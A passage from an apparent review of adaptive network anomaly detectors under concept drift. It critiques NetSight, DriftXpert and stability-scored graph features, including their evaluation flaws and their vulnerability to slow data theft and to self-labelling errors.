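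Neither method protects against the slow theft. Each day's theft resembles the previous day's normal traffic, so the weights adapt to it, as does the trend in the time-series method. Stricter confidence limits would not help, because a patient intruder can take less each day.

### Updating from the detector's own labels

Some newer methods start with a classifier and use it to label later traffic. *Adaptive Anomaly Detection in Evolving Network Environments* (Mousavipour, Dimanchev and Ghaderi, 2025) describes one such method, NetSight. It needs no analysts after deployment, but it needs labelled attacks at the start, so it isn't an anomaly detector in the narrow sense of one trained only on normal data.

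NetSight trains an autoencoder to give normal flows similar codes and attacks different ones. It then scores each training flow by its similarity to the average normal flow, and fits one bell curve to the scores of normal flows and another to those of attacks. A new flow gets the label of whichever curve is higher at its score. NetSight does this for both the encoder's and the decoder's outputs, and uses the output whose two curves are further apart. It checks for a shift and selects items much as OWAD does, but uses its own labels instead of an analyst's.

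The update uses distillation, in which a new model, the student, learns partly by imitating an older one, the teacher. NetSight's student starts as a copy of the teacher. For each selected flow $i$, the similarities to the other selected flows become a probability distribution,

$$P(j \mid i) = \frac{\exp h(i,j)}{\sum_{k\ne i}\exp h(i,k)},$$

where $h(i,j)$ is the similarity of the codes of flows $i$ and $j$. Training penalises differences between the teacher's distribution and the student's. If the teacher considered two flows alike, the student should too, even if both codes have moved. This helps the student remember what the teacher knew, but the teacher's mistakes survive as well.

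Dragoi and colleagues had already tried a basic form of distillation on the Kyoto data. It improved their masked-feature model by up to about 3 percentage points on average, compared with training that ignores the order of the years. This gain is small compared with the model's fall from 87% in 2013 to 24% in 2014. Distillation is designed to prevent forgetting, which was not the main problem in 2014.

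Mousavipour and colleagues trained NetSight on Kyoto traffic from 2007, updated it once with traffic from 2011, and tested it on each year from 2011 to 2014. For 2011, NetSight had an F1 of 96.3%, and OWAD, with labels for 5% of the new data, had 89.3%. By 2013 the scores were closer, at 96.1% and 95.6%. These scores are less impressive than they look, because at the recording's overall attack share, a detector that flagged every flow would have an F1 between 89% and 94%.

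On the 2014 traffic, the reported balanced accuracy, which is the average of the detection rate and the share of normal flows that raise no alarm, was between 49% and 50% for every method, including OWAD and full retraining. That is no better than guessing. The test doesn't support the paper's conclusion that none of the models can adapt to such a drastic shift, because NetSight and OWAD were last updated on 2011 traffic and were given none from 2014 to learn from. It does show that one update can't be expected to keep a detector working for three years.

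A second test moved the methods from CIC-IDS2017 to CICDDoS2019, a dataset of flood attacks. NetSight's update raised its F1 by only 1.4%, from a starting value of 41.8%, while full retraining raised it by 7.0%. This test has serious weaknesses: about 98% of the normal flows from 2019 were synthetic, because the original data contained too few, and the features included addresses, flow identifiers and timestamps, which can reveal which flows are attacks. Full retraining did better than NetSight in both tests, and Mousavipour and colleagues defend the lighter update mainly on the grounds that it uses fewer resources.

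NetSight relies on the old bell curves to label new traffic correctly. Suppose a hospital starts sending large scans to an outside laboratory, and the scans look more like the data thefts in the training set than like the hospital's earlier traffic. NetSight labels them as attacks, and its contrastive training then pushes them further from normal traffic. If a new attack resembles ordinary web browsing, NetSight labels it as normal and trains on it. The process doesn't include an analyst who could correct either mistake.

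DriftXpert, a 2026 system from Zha and colleagues, also starts from a classifier of benign and malicious traffic, but focuses more on deciding when to update. At regular intervals, it clusters the codes of recent flows and checks for drift without labels, using two measures, one based on a confidence interval and the other on the share of outliers. It trains a new model only if it finds drift. During training, it keeps the new codes consistent with those of the old model, averages weights across rounds and freezes some weights.

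DriftXpert doesn't need to store old traffic, which may contain private information. OWAD and RTTAD keep old normal examples for comparison, so they are harder to use where privacy rules require a company to delete its records. But without old examples, DriftXpert's only information about earlier traffic comes from the old model.

Updating only after drift leaves fewer chances for contamination, but it doesn't make each update safer. A flood of unusual flows could itself trigger an update, just when the recent data contain the most attacks. A slow theft of a few files would probably not trigger one. Zha and colleagues exclude drift caused by an adversary from their threat model, although they do consider attackers who imitate harmless changes. A defender who uses such a trigger should have someone investigate the cause of the drift before training begins.

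### Features that need fewer updates

A defender can also reduce the need for updates by choosing features that change less. Michel, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis*, give each feature a stability score before training any model. The score combines how far the feature's statistics move from one period to the next with how far they have moved from the start. The second measure catches features that drift slowly in one direction, which look stable when only neighbouring periods are compared.

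Many of their candidate features describe who communicates with whom, rather than the size or duration of individual flows. A port scan has to contact many services, whatever software the attacker uses, so its pattern of connections should change less than its byte counts. They used UGR16, a dataset of internet-access traffic, to compare detectors that received no updates. In the last test period, detectors using the stable features scored 0.60 on a measure of how much detection performance survived, compared with 0.52 for all the features based on groups of connected machines and 0.38 for ordinary flow features.

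These features are suited to detecting attacks that create unusual connections, such as scans and floods. A thief who sends files to a cloud service that the company already uses may leave the pattern of connections unchanged. The method also depends on features that were stable in the past staying stable. On the Kyoto network, the share of UDP traffic would have looked fairly stable from 2006 to 2013, but it jumped in 2014.
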